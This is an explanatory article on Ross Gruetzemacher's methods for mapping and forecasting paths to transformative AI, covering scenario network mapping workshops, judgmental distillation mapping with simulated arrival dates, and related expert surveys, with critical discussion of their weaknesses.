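# Ross Gruetzemacher's scenario network mapping for paths to transformative AI

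## Why Gruetzemacher wanted a map of paths rather than a date

Scenario network mapping (SNM) is a workshop method for exploring the future. Participants think up many small possible events and join them with arrows in one diagram to show the different ways one might lead to another. Dennis List, a researcher in Adelaide, Australia, created the method and described it in his doctoral thesis, *Scenario network mapping* (2005). In 2019 Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University in Alabama, and his adviser David Paradice proposed using it to explore how researchers might build artificial general intelligence. They argued for this use in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) and designed a modified workshop in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*. Gruetzemacher also devised a second method, which adds probabilities and dates to such a map, and included both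 methods in his dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities at about the human level. Some of these papers use "human-level AI" (HLAI) instead, and Gruetzemacher treats the two as the same forecasting target. In 2019 he pointed out that there was no definitive test for it and that people disagree about what would count. Transformative AI is a wider term, which he defines in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) as any set of AI technologies that could dramatically change social structures or the quality of life of social groups. A large collection of specialised AI services could meet that definition even if none of them matched the full range of human abilities. In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer this term partly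 because "AGI" and "human-level AI" are poorly defined and do not necessarily pick out what matters most for society. The workshop map covers routes to AGI, while the wider forecasting scheme is aimed at transformative AI.

### List's scenario network mapping

List was reacting against ordinary scenario planning, which futurists at the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s and the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s. Planners describe several futures and ask how an organisation would fare in each. According to List (2007), in *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*, planners usually write three or four scenarios, each typically five to ten pages long, with no links between them.

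List's favourite example of what goes wrong is a 1997 study of information technology in the year 2000. It crossed two questions, whether computing would be interactive or passive and whether it would serve the masses or minorities, to get four contrasting scenarios. The Web was interactive in some ways and passive in others, and it served both the majority and every niche, so all four scenarios came true together. List also complained that the method was laborious. Shell took more than a year to develop a set of scenarios, and when something unexpected happened, planners could not easily revise the set and had to begin again.

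SNM therefore uses many more scenarios, describes each much more briefly, and links them together. Its basic unit is the event tree, which List adapted from a planning method of the German aid agency GTZ. One event is the trunk, with its causes as roots on the left and its possible outcomes as branches on the right, so time runs from left to right. In List's method, every event has several causes and nearly always more than one outcome. For example, the trunk might be the invention of attention mechanisms, which let a neural network weigh the parts of its input against one another. Earlier work on deep neural networks would be among the roots. Better language models would be a branch, and a machine that can answer questions about a simple text would branch off from that.

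When participants join the trees, so that an outcome of one event becomes a cause of another, they get a directed graph. It consists of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges), and each arrow means that one development helps to cause the next. Under what List's method calls the holonic principle, every node is both part of a larger system and a system that people can break into smaller parts. A group can write "language understanding" on a single note, carry on with the rest of the diagram, and break that note into its components later.

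List designed the process for people with no experience of scenario planning. About 20 of them, from as many interested groups as possible, meet for four half-day workshops. Gruetzemacher and Paradice consider 15 to 20 ideal. The participants first work forward from the present, asking what might follow. They then pick several endpoints at a target date and work backward from those. Finally, they write event trees for developments in between and add them where they seem most relevant or most likely to cause trouble. List says this produces about 200 events, too many for anyone to take in, so the group merges them into 40 or 50 larger scenarios. Gruetzemacher describes a cut from several hundred ideas to between 30 and 50.

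Gruetzemacher reports that List settled on four half-days and about 20 people after six case studies. The applications in List's shorter accounts are social and political. Members of a group of service clubs proposed three routes into their future: minimal change, a business-like rationalisation, and a transformation that returned to the clubs' original purpose. The routes began and ended in similar places but differed in what happened along the way, which a set of end-state scenarios would not show. List also demonstrated the method on the war in Iraq. In such examples people cause the changes, and in the last stage of the process participants ask, for every arrow, which group could bring the change about, how and why.

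### The argument for a map

Most earlier forecasts of AGI were timelines, that is, years by which experts expected it to arrive. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* calls forecasts that consist solely of timelines undesirable, and the case for applying scenario network mapping to AI starts from this objection. One survey of machine-learning researchers that Gruetzemacher discusses produced medians of 45 years until human-level machine intelligence and 120 years until the automation of all human jobs. A government or a funder could not learn from these numbers what would have to happen first, which research to watch, or what might delay progress. A map could let researchers compare the resources, risks and technical obstacles on different routes.

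Gruetzemacher thought dates were useful, but he objected to relying "solely" on them. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), a survey of people attending three AI conferences in 2018, calls accurate forecasts and timelines necessary for preparing policy. A map without dates doesn't show a planner how soon to act, and his second method was meant to fill that gap.

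The argument also assumes that there may be many routes to AGI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice compare two proposals. In 2016, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed raising a learning machine in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher sets it tasks, rewards it and communicates with it in natural language. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues took human infants as their guide. They wanted machines to have an early grasp of physical objects and other minds, build new ideas out of old parts, and reason with models of cause and effect. The two proposals, neither of which was drawn as a graph, overlap, especially in their emphasis on learning how to learn, but laboratories following different proposals would not do the same things in the same order.

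A tool that shows only one route is inadequate if there are many. Technology roadmapping is a standard way for companies and industries to plan research, and Philips Medical Systems and the Semiconductor Industry Association have used it successfully. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, say that a technology roadmap typically shows "a single progression of developmental milestones" from a known start to a desired result. Such a roadmap can work for a chip industry that agrees on its present technology and its next target, but AGI researchers had not agreed on a starting point or a target.

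This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe roadmapping as flexible and list eight graphical formats for it, including graphs and flow charts, so a roadmap can branch. Their case against roadmapping has to rest on how people usually practise it, and on their criticism elsewhere that it lacks rigour and relies heavily on visual aids.

Ordinary scenario planning covers too few futures to map the possible paths to AGI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice put the usual number at two to eight. If a route to AGI has three stages, with four candidate technologies at each, and any candidate can lead to any candidate at the next stage, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible routes. Conventional planning would need 64 written scenarios to cover them, while a graph needs 12 nodes and 32 arrows.

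Gruetzemacher and Paradice therefore concluded that a map of AGI should be a graph in which many routes can cross. They found three existing methods that could draw any number of scenarios as a directed graph, and they named the group "scenario mapping techniques". The three were SNM, cognitive maps, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced in the 1970s to chart people's beliefs about causes, and fuzzy cognitive maps, a version with numerical weights that a computer can process. They preferred SNM because of the holonic principle. Nobody could fully describe the parts of an AGI system, so they wanted a diagram that could include a vague node until someone could break it down.

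### The 2009 roadmap workshop

Gruetzemacher and Paradice's main evidence came from an October 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, which they describe as the only systematic attempt to map the technical landscape of human-level AI. The organisers wanted participants to agree on a series of milestones leading from the AI of the day to AGI. They picked the thirteen experts who took part because human-level AI was their main research subject. Drawing on later books by Ben Goertzel, one of the participants, Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that the group could agree on very little because people tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers afterwards compared AGI to the peak of a mountain range, with many ways up and no way to tell from below which is easiest.

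What the group did produce was a grid. One axis followed the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from infancy to adult reasoning, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them. On it the participants placed seven milestone scenarios, each a set of tasks in a particular environment:

- learning to play video games in general
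- understanding a story or a scene
- learning in a preschool
- reading at grade-school level
- learning in a high-school classroom
- the Wozniak test, in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes coffee
- the Nilsson test, which requires AI able to do most of the jobs that people do for pay

No arrows connect them. Adams and colleagues, who wrote up the workshop, present this as a decision and call the result an initial road map. Researchers who started from robotics or deep learning often wanted machines to master perception and movement before language and inference, while those who started from logic tended to prefer the reverse. Any fixed order would have favoured somebody's approach, so the group left the order out. This calmer account is compatible with Goertzel's disappointment, but it suggests that the workshop chose not to set a path, rather than that it tried to find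 one and failed.

By 2019 parts of the grid looked out of date. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that advances in games called 43.75% of it into question, and that the new language models arguably raised the total to more than 50%. They do not explain the calculation, but 43.75% is exactly seven sixteenths, so they were probably measuring area on the grid. If so, the figure depends heavily on how the 2009 group drew the grid. Video-game learning takes up a large area because games range from *Pong*, which needs only simple vision, to three-dimensional adventures that demand strategy.

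The achievements also matched the milestones only loosely. Adams and colleagues had asked for a single system that could learn a wide range of games, including ones its developers had never seen. One of the advances Gruetzemacher and Paradice cite is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play *StarCraft II*. In a footnote, they warn that it would be extreme to read these percentages as realistic indicators of progress towards human-level AI, and equally extreme to dismiss them entirely, and in their workshop paper they call the amount of true progress "debatable". The percentages do support the more limited claim that a ten-year-old map needed redrawing.

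### What follows from the 2009 result

Gruetzemacher and Paradice say that the best evidence for their new techniques is the unsuccessful roadmapping workshop of 2009. That is a weak inference, because the failure of one method does not show that another will succeed. If the workshop failed because of its format, a graph should help, since it can include both a route that starts with perception and one that starts with language, and participants don't have to agree on either. The account by Adams and colleagues gives this explanation some support, since they left the arrows out because of a dispute over order. But experts who promote their own research in a roadmapping session will presumably do the same in an SNM session. The graph might then be little more than a record of everyone's favourite route, without showing which routes are any good.

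There was a little direct evidence for SNM too. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report excellent results from an extension of the method that İdil Gaziulusoy and colleagues published in 2013, for companies planning a shift to sustainable production. In a footnote to the same paper, they concede that people typically use scenario mapping for the system surrounding a technology, such as markets, economic pressures and research in related fields, rather than for its technical components. They answer that AGI research is unique because it attempts to create an artificial mind, and that ordinary roadmapping fails for this reason. But if AGI is unlike every other technology, success with sustainable production is weak evidence that SNM can handle it.

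Gruetzemacher and Paradice fall back on the argument that there is little to lose. At worst, they write, the exercise would bring no real benefit to anyone's understanding, and the field would still have an updated map that puts several frameworks for AGI in one directed graph. This is a reasonable argument for a trial, which would take a few half-days from perhaps 20 people. It is a less convincing argument for the map itself. A graph that adds nothing to understanding is not very useful just because it is recent, and one that omits the route AI research actually takes could lead funders and policymakers to watch the wrong places. In the same discussion, Gruetzemacher and Paradice also give a more modest version of their conclusion, which the 2009 evidence does support, that the earlier result "underscores the need to test the methods".

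## How the workshop builds a map of paths to AGI

Gruetzemacher and Paradice call their version of the workshop AGI-SNM. It produces a map with two layers, one showing technologies and the other showing milestones, which are achievements an observer could use to judge how far researchers had got along a path. The workshop takes about 16 hours, in four sessions over two days. Gruetzemacher and Paradice want 15 to 20 participants, as in List's workshop, because fewer than 10 experts would lack diversity and large groups are slow and chaotic.

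A facilitator runs the sessions in a room with plenty of bare wall, and participants do nearly all the work on paper. To make an event tree, they put a large sticky note in the middle of an A3 sheet and add smaller ones around it, using one colour for causes and another for outcomes. The sheets go up on the wall, and the facilitator helps the group connect them with ribbon.

### The four sessions

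The first session lasts about three hours and deals with the present. Participants name the core technologies that drive AI research, form a group for each, and list its recent milestones. They vote on the milestones with coloured stickers. Everyone gets the same number of stickers and may put more than one on a single milestone. The groups then draw event trees for the milestones they consider most important, and combine and link the trees on the wall. The result shows how AI reached its current state, with some first guesses about what may follow.

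The second session takes about five hours and starts with small groups proposing and exploring different visions of how researchers might arrive at AGI. In their companion paper, Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggest also starting from published frameworks, such as Mikolov's simulated kindergarten or Lake's list of human-like abilities.

The participants then divide into two groups. The forward-flow group starts from the results of the first session and asks which technologies are likely to come next on the way to AGI. The backward-flow group starts from the visions and asks what would have to come before them. Doing both helps because people who work only forward may list the next few improvements to current systems and never get near AGI, while people who work only backward may list requirements that nobody knows how to start on. When both groups name the same technology, they have found a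 possible connection between today's research and one of the visions.

Participants merge duplicate technologies, and the facilitator divides the rest between two small groups, ideally of three to five people each. The groups draw an event tree for each technology. By the end of the first day, the wall shows the present on the left and future technologies to its right, most of them still unconnected. Gruetzemacher and Paradice strongly recommend a second facilitator for this session because the two groups work at the same time.

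The third session also takes about five hours. Participants revise what they made the day before, and the facilitator leads them in joining the trees with ribbon. They vote again, this time on whole trees and individual notes, using different colours for high and low priority. With the facilitator, the group decides what to combine or throw out and looks for gaps between paths and notes that are too vague. Breakout groups draw new trees for these, which go up between the old ones or beside the notes they explain. At this point the facilitator adds the ribbons without consulting the group, on the grounds that the connections are self-evident. That may often be true, but each ribbon is a claim about cause and effect, and the experts have had the least chance to dispute these ones.

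About three hours remain for the last session. Participants vote on the trees they have just added, discuss the results, condense the map once more and settle on a final version. They then form groups around the main future technologies and propose milestones for each. After another vote, the facilitator guides them in removing unnecessary or unpopular milestones. The finished map on the wall has both layers, and someone then has to enter it into a computer, most easily as a spreadsheet. A diagram of the two layers may have to be drawn by hand, since Gruetzemacher and Paradice knew of no software that would do it automatically.

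### An invented example

The following event trees are invented for illustration. Suppose two breakout groups drew them in 2019 for two technologies, a learned world model and a household robot. A learned world model is software that has learned to predict what its possible actions would lead to.

| Causes (left) | Technology (centre) | Possible outcomes (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Video prediction; learning by trial and reward | Learned world model | Planning in unfamiliar places; robots that need less practice |
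| Planning in unfamiliar places; following spoken instructions | Household robot that can learn new chores | Robot that can learn most manual jobs; large stores of data on everyday tasks |

"Planning in unfamiliar places" is an outcome of the world model and a cause of the household robot, so the facilitator can join the two trees there. The wall now shows a route from video prediction, through world models and planning, to a robot that can learn most manual jobs. It also shows that this route needs progress on spoken instructions, which the first group had not considered.

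Somebody then objects that "planning in unfamiliar places" is too vague. Participants apply the holonic principle and break it into three abilities: predicting the results of an action, choosing intermediate goals, and noticing that a plan has failed. The world model would supply the first, but nothing on the wall leads to the other two, so a breakout group has to draw trees for them. The group had missed these two problems because planning seemed to follow directly from a good world model.

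In the last session, the participants might add a milestone to this route, such as a robot cooking a simple meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. An outsider could check whether the milestone had been reached without understanding how the robot works.

### How to read the finished map

A reader can trace the arrows back from a vision of AGI to the present, or forward from a current technology to see where it might lead. The points where routes cross are probably the most useful part of the map. If a technology lies on many routes, a funder has a reason to support it without knowing which route will succeed. If removing one note would break a route, anyone relying on that route should find out how hard that step is.

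The map has no probabilities or dates. Its left-to-right layout shows only the order of events, so two neighbouring notes could be one year apart or thirty. A connection that every participant considers nearly certain gets the same ribbon as an unlikely one. Readers also can't judge how likely AGI is by counting the routes, because ten routes that all depend on the same doubtful invention may together be less likely to lead to AGI than a single route that doesn't need it.

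The arrows are also ambiguous. When two point to the same technology, researchers might need both causes, or either might be enough. List stresses that an event often needs several conditions at once, and compares this to the military idea that a successful attack takes opportunity, capability and intention. A map of alternative paths must also allow for substitutes. In the invented example, the household robot needs both planning and spoken instructions, but a group might later add typed instructions as a substitute for spoken ones, and the new ribbon would look just like the others. The published procedure has no step for marking the difference. Participants could mark it with ribbon colours, which Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggest for more complex maps, but without a rule like this, a reader cannot tell how many problems researchers must solve to complete a route.

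Gruetzemacher and Paradice illustrate their procedure with a generic diagram and say that a real map would have many more technologies and milestones. The closest existing example they name is a flow chart by the AI Roadmap Institute. That chart is less technical and follows possible developments in a race between AI developers.

### What they changed, and what they borrowed

List's workshop begins with the host group's history. Participants discuss unfinished business and "prouds and sorries", map the people with a stake in the outcome, and set out their goals. AGI-SNM replaces all of this with current technologies and recent milestones, and its nodes represent technologies instead of the events used in List's method.

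The last session has changed even more. After List's participants have asked who could bring about each change and why, they look for the values and worldviews behind those motives and use them to think of further events. Gruetzemacher and Paradice use that session for milestones instead. This makes their map easier to check, because milestones are much easier to observe than worldviews. But the map no longer shows who would pursue a route or why. Two routes might look equally good on it even though several rich companies are working on one and nobody is paying for the other. For a government that wants to know what is coming, that difference could matter more than the technical details.

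The schedule is also shorter. List's four sessions can take up to four weeks, with a week between them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice considered this reasonable only for organisations, whose staff are already in one place, so they fitted everything into two days. This gives participants one night to notice mistakes or look things up. The third session opens with a review of earlier work, but participants are tired and not very likely to find many problems with a tree they drew the previous afternoon.

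They also drew on the sustainability version of SNM. In *System innovation for sustainability at product development level* (2010), Gaziulusoy, Boyle and McDowall presented a method for connecting a company's product development team's decisions with the much larger changes a society would have to make to become sustainable. They had the teams describe a sustainable society in the distant future, then draw maps from the present to that society to identify alternative paths for innovation. The problem of AGI is similar, because people know what they are working on now and have some idea of the goal, but don't know what lies between.

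It is less clear exactly what AGI-SNM took from this version. Gruetzemacher and Paradice credit it for the generic diagram, which they redrew with their own two layers, and cite it as a precedent for altering List's process. The terms forward-flow and backward-flow may also come from the 2013 article they cite, which has "double-flow" in its title, though List's participants had already worked in both directions.

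In *System innovation for sustainability*, the doctoral thesis behind the method, Gaziulusoy (2010) describes an unresolved trade-off between saving time and money on the workshops and getting results of any depth. The shorter, two-day workshop on AGI is likely to involve the same trade-off. Fifteen people in breakout groups of five can work on only three trees at once, and the second session must also cover the visions and the flow analysis.

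### The development workshop

Before publishing the procedure in 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice held one development workshop, with early-career AGI researchers, and used it to design the four sessions. They reported that a large majority of the participants found it enlightening and very valuable. Their paper does not give the workshop's date, the number of participants or the resulting map. They recommended more development workshops to refine the technique, said that a complete manual would need further research, and called for a session with leading experts.

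It is not clear whether that session ever took place. In the abstract of his 2020 dissertation, Gruetzemacher writes that he "developed and demonstrated" two new mapping techniques, but he does not say there who took part in the demonstrations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda from the same project, refers readers to the dissertation for a fuller explanation of the techniques and their application. It also describes mapping the technological landscape as critical to AI governance research and says that little work on it is publicly known.

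The participants' praise matters because researchers wouldn't give up two days for a method that bored or annoyed them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice also hoped that a map would introduce young researchers to the field, and young researchers are well placed to judge whether they learned anything. Leading experts may get less out of the exercise because they already know the main approaches and have more invested in their own.

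But people can enjoy a workshop and learn from one another while drawing a bad map, so their satisfaction is no evidence that the arrows are right or that the map includes the important routes. Nor does it show that another group would have drawn a similar map. A simple check would be to run the workshop twice with different experts and compare the results. If the maps had little in common, each would mainly reflect who had been invited.

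The evidence for the sustainability version has a similar weakness. Gaziulusoy and colleagues tested it in the field, and participants said it helped them bring sustainability into their decisions and was worthwhile for their companies. This is better evidence than a general statement that the day was valuable, since product developers know how they make decisions. But the participants were judging how useful the process was to them, and nobody could yet know whether their maps of a distant future were any good.

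### Who votes

Participants vote with stickers in three of the four sessions, and the results help decide what stays on the wall. Gruetzemacher and Paradice say only that the number of stickers is fixed. If 15 people get five each and ten of them belong to the same research programme, those ten control 50 of the 75 votes. They could skew the results without coordinating if they each sincerely considered their own field the most important. The 2009 roadmap workshop suggests that they would, since experts there tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research.

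How much this matters depends on how the other five vote. If the group keeps the ten items with the most stickers, the majority can take eight of the places by putting six stickers on each of eight items. If the other five people each put all five of their stickers on a different favourite, at most two of those favourites can be kept. But if the five agree, they can put eight or nine stickers on each of three items, and the majority doesn't have enough stickers to displace any of them. Letting people put several stickers on one item therefore protects a united minority fairly well. It does much less for a lone researcher with an unusual idea, even though one of the main reasons for holding the workshop is to find what most of the field has overlooked.

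The case for a graph was that researchers with rival views would not have to agree on a path. Condensing the map by popularity gives up some of that advantage each time. Still, a map without any selection would be unreadable, and the majority may be right. If ten out of 15 experts work on an approach, that may be because it is promising.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice offer some protection for ideas that few participants support. They want a diverse group, but they set no quotas for different approaches, and a group of 15 can easily be less diverse than a group of 10. They recommend well-informed outsiders, but only when an organisation holds the workshop for itself. The breakout groups help more, because a handful of people can put a vision or a technology on the wall without anyone else's approval, and the backward-flow group can bring back an idea that lost the vote in the first session.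 However, this doesn't protect ideas when participants are cutting down the map, which is when they are at risk.

The group discusses what to combine or delete rather than letting the votes decide automatically, so a good facilitator can speak up for an unpopular route. But the facilitator also assigns the technologies to groups and draws some of the connections alone, so a facilitator who favours one approach could make matters worse. A firm rule would be safer, such as requiring every vision from the second session to keep at least one complete route to the present, however few stickers it gets. The organisers could also photograph the wall before each round of cuts and publish the pictures with the map.

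Organisers could also consult more people before the workshop. In their companion paper, Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose an online wiki that would describe every known architecture for human-level AI. They also suggest the Delphi technique, in which organisers question experts anonymously over several rounds, and note that one commercial version reaches up to 500 people. Either would give the workshop a longer list of ideas to start with, but its participants would still decide which ones to keep.

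## Adding probabilities and dates to the map

An AGI-SNM map shows which technologies might lead to others, but not when. Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) to add dates. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* describes how a team of forecasters could condense data, forecasts and expert opinion into a small graph, then use a computer simulation to estimate when each technology on it might arrive.

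Experts can give useful forecasts for technologies a step or two beyond current research, but Gruetzemacher thought that no existing technique could directly forecast those further along the path. He notes that even the best forecasters do no better than chance on events more than five years away. In JDM, people therefore forecast only the nearer technologies, and the simulation calculates dates for the rest.

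### From evidence to a small graph

The forecasters start by collecting historical data, extrapolated trends, existing expert forecasts and scenarios. Some of the data comes from tech mining, which uses software to search patents and the internet for signs of where a technology is heading. The scenarios can come from interviews, an AGI-SNM workshop or an earlier round of JDM.

This is far too much for one person to assess, so the forecasters break it into questions for individual experts. Over several rounds of interviews and questionnaires, the experts comment on the trends, the scenarios and the connections between them. An interviewer might show an expert a chart that extends a past trend into the future and ask whether the extension is reasonable. An expert who disagrees has to explain why and suggest a better one. The interviewer can then raise economic limits on the trend, or objections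 from other experts.

The forecasters combine the answers into one graph, usually with six to twenty technologies. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this leaves a lot to their judgment. In an AGI-SNM workshop, participants can at least see which notes are removed from the wall. An expert in a JDM interview may see only part of the material and might never learn that the forecasters have dropped a route.

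The graph starts from first-order nodes, the technologies that the forecasters believe they can forecast directly. For each technology, they need a range of possible dates and a probability for each date. They can get these from a Delphi study, a prediction market (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens), or superforecasting (which combines the estimates of people who have proved good at forecasting).

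A Monte Carlo simulation then produces dates for the later technologies, which depend on the first-order ones. In each run, the computer draws an arrival date for each first-order technology and follows the links to calculate when the later ones arrive. If language understanding at some specified level arrives by 2035 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, its forecast chance of arriving by then is 30%.

Gruetzemacher's article includes a sample graph in which better adaptive learning and language understanding lead to general intelligence. He assigned the graph's input distributions at random and warned that it was not a forecast.

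### How the links change the date

Each link in the sample graph has a weight that represents the strength of the causal relationship. The article doesn't explain how a weight affects a date, but it refers readers to an online notebook for the calculations. The illustration below uses a simpler rule, which is not Gruetzemacher's.

Suppose technology A will arrive in 2, 4 or 6 years and technology B in 3, 5 or 7, with each date equally likely and the two independent. This gives nine equally likely combinations of dates. Technology C arrives two years after its requirements are met.

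If C needs both, it can't happen until the later one arrives. Across the nine combinations, the later one arrives after 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 years. The middle value is 6, so C's median is 8 years. If either is enough, only the earlier one matters. It arrives after 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 years. The middle value is 3, so C's median is 5 years.

A and B might also tend to be early or late together, perhaps because both need the same computer chips. In the extreme case, only three combinations remain: 2 and 3 years, 4 and 5 years, or 6 and 7 years.

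| Median time until C | A and B independent | A and B early or late together |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | 8 years | 7 years |
| Either is enough | 5 years | 6 years |

The estimates for A and B are the same in all four cases, yet C's median ranges from 5 to 8 years. Forecasters who start from an AGI-SNM map would have to ask the experts which rule applies, since the workshop's ribbons look the same under either rule. They would also have to ask whether the inputs' dates are likely to be correlated. Separate forecasts for A and B can't show this, and a simulation that draws each date separately assumes no correlation.

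If the experts are evenly divided over whether C needs both A and B, the computer could choose one of the two rules at random in each run. If A and B are independent, C is equally likely to arrive after 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 years. This forecast is vaguer than a forecast from either rule alone, but it includes the experts' doubt about the graph itself.

The two-year delay is a bigger problem because it's a judgment about a technology that depends on technologies nobody has built yet, and JDM was supposed to avoid such judgments. Longer paths have more of these delays, so dates near the end of a graph depend less on the inputs that people know how to forecast.

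### How JDM differs from the other mapping techniques

Gruetzemacher's 2019 article compares JDM with the three older scenario mapping techniques. All four can produce qualitative scenarios.

| Technique | Typical number of scenarios | Quantitative? | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNM | 30–50 | No | Handles complex cases with many scenarios | Takes a lot of time and 15–20 experts |
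| Cognitive maps | 8–24 | No | Quick to develop in a workshop; useful across several organisations | Weak scenario development; lack of rigour |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8–18 | Yes | Flexible; can combine several people's cognitive maps | Limited quantitative and judgmental value |
| JDM | 6–30 | Yes | Gives probabilistic forecasts for complex cases | Needs many resources and a diverse group of experts |

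JDM is closest to a fuzzy cognitive map, in which every node has a value between 0 and 1 and every arrow has a weight, so a computer can calculate how changing one node affects the others. If a user raises the value for research funding, the value for language understanding might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. These values are not probabilities or dates. JDM keeps the weighted graph and adds arrival dates.

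It also has fewer nodes than an SNM map, so someone has to decide which of the workshop's routes to merge or leave out. An unusual route that was kept after the workshop's sticker exercise could disappear at this stage. As a partial solution, Gruetzemacher suggests keeping the holonic principle, so that a node in the small graph can open into a more detailed map. But each extra level of detail would need more forecasts, and he expected costs to rise accordingly.

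### The holistic framework

JDM is the centre of what Gruetzemacher calls a holistic framework. Forecasters supply JDM with tech mining, technical and social indicators, interviews and surveys, which he considers more or less essential. AGI-SNM, the Delphi technique, prediction markets and superforecasting are optional. An organisation could therefore use the framework without holding a mapping workshop, as long as it got its scenarios elsewhere.

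The forecasters use the results to choose better questions and update their indicators for the next round, perhaps once a year. Repeating the process can correct the graph as well as the dates. In the example with independent dates, suppose A arrives after two years. If C needs both A and B, its median moves from year 8 to year 7. If either is enough, C should appear in year 4. If year 4 passes without C, the forecasters would have evidence that C needs B as well.

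Planners use the results too. A JDM graph leaves out politics, economics and society, so planners add these with conventional scenario planning, which produces stories suitable for the public and politicians. They can also use SNM to explore events in more detail, and a role-playing game to practise their decisions.

Before JDM, AI experts can use the AGI-SNM workshop to map technical routes. After JDM, planners use a version of SNM closer to List's original to explore what might happen around those technologies, such as how governments and companies might react. This later stage doesn't need AI experts, but planners would have to adapt List's workshop to start from a technology map, and Gruetzemacher warns that the results might be too sensitive to publish.

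Researchers are still interested in combining forecasts with scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than planning around a single estimate, and setting concrete triggers for revising those scenarios. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners would have to reconsider any scenario that assumed slow progress. A list of triggers serves some of the same purposes as Gruetzemacher's annual update and takes much less work to maintain than a simulation.

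### What the dissertation tried

According to the abstract of his 2020 dissertation, Gruetzemacher tried a survey, interviews, bibliometric analysis (the statistical study of publications) and the Delphi technique, as well as his two mapping methods. He travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for the project, according to a profile published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

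Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran the survey in the summer of 2018. They approached people at random at two large AI conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at a smaller one in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. They avoided terms such as AGI and instead asked when AI would be able to do a given share of "human tasks", meaning everything people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Some questions were about many narrow systems working collectively, and others were about a single broadly capable system.

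| Scenario | Median years until a 10% chance | Until a 50% chance | Until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems can do 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems can do 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broad system can do 90% | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems can do 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system can do 99% | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers. When asked directly what share of tasks AI could do, respondents gave medians of 21.5% at the time, 40% for five years later and 60% for ten years later. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% after seven and a half years, not ten.

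People at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates than other respondents for every scenario, and narrower ranges. For one broad system able to do 99% of tasks, the statistical model implies their dates were a little less than half as far away as other respondents'. That estimate is adjusted for job, region and gender, and depends on the researchers having used natural logarithms. Forecasters using JDM would face the same problem, because they couldn't use a simulation to decide which group of experts to believe.

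The survey also included four questions about near-term events, such as the arrival of self-driving cars, to test how well people forecast. Some of these events were still in the future, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead looked for respondents who had claimed certainty by giving a probability of 0% or 100%. Of 157 experts, 41 had done so at least once. Adjusting for this produced inconclusive results.

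The published version of *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) highlighted a one-in-ten chance that AI would outperform people at 90% of tasks within the decade. This forecasts an outcome without describing a path to it, so it couldn't serve as a first-order node in a JDM graph. Forecasters could still compare it with the dates their simulation produced.

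The Delphi study was meant instead to find out what researchers in AI forecasting should work on. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher and four colleagues invited 32 experts, of whom 15 suggested questions and methods. Twelve then scored the combined list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question rated most important, with an average of 4.62, was how to validate forecasts of AI progress. Finding the most plausible paths to transformative AI scored 4.2 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility, well below the average of 3.35.

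Methods that combine statistics with judgment, as JDM does, scored 4.52 for importance, the highest of any method. Scenario analysis alone scored 3.59, slightly below average. This is encouraging for Gruetzemacher's general approach, but only six people scored the combined methods, and they were not judging JDM specifically. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors also warn that the people who chose to take part may not have been typical. Five of the 15 participants had never published on the subject, while all 17 people who didn't respond had.

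Much less information is available about the JDM trial. According to the dissertation's abstract, two of the project's techniques produced forecasts, but it doesn't identify them. The survey was probably one. JDM is a plausible second, since the published Delphi study produced research priorities and an AGI-SNM map has no dates, but the second could also have been the interviews or the bibliometric analysis. The abstract doesn't give the number of experts in the JDM trial or any dates it produced.

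*Forecasting AI Progress*, which came out a month after the dissertation, adds to the uncertainty by saying that the holistic framework and a rival proposal by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had "yet to be demonstrated in practice". According to its abstract, the dissertation did demonstrate such a framework. Gruetzemacher may have run a small demonstration that he and his co-authors didn't count as practical use.

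### The cost of experts

The most obvious objection to JDM is that it needs too many experts, who have to judge the trends, the links and often the first-order forecasts, then do it again in the next round. The organisers of the Delphi study could find only 32 suitable people to invite, and fewer than half responded. The study advises researchers who are inexperienced at questioning experts not to practise on AI experts, who might tire of it and refuse to take part in future.

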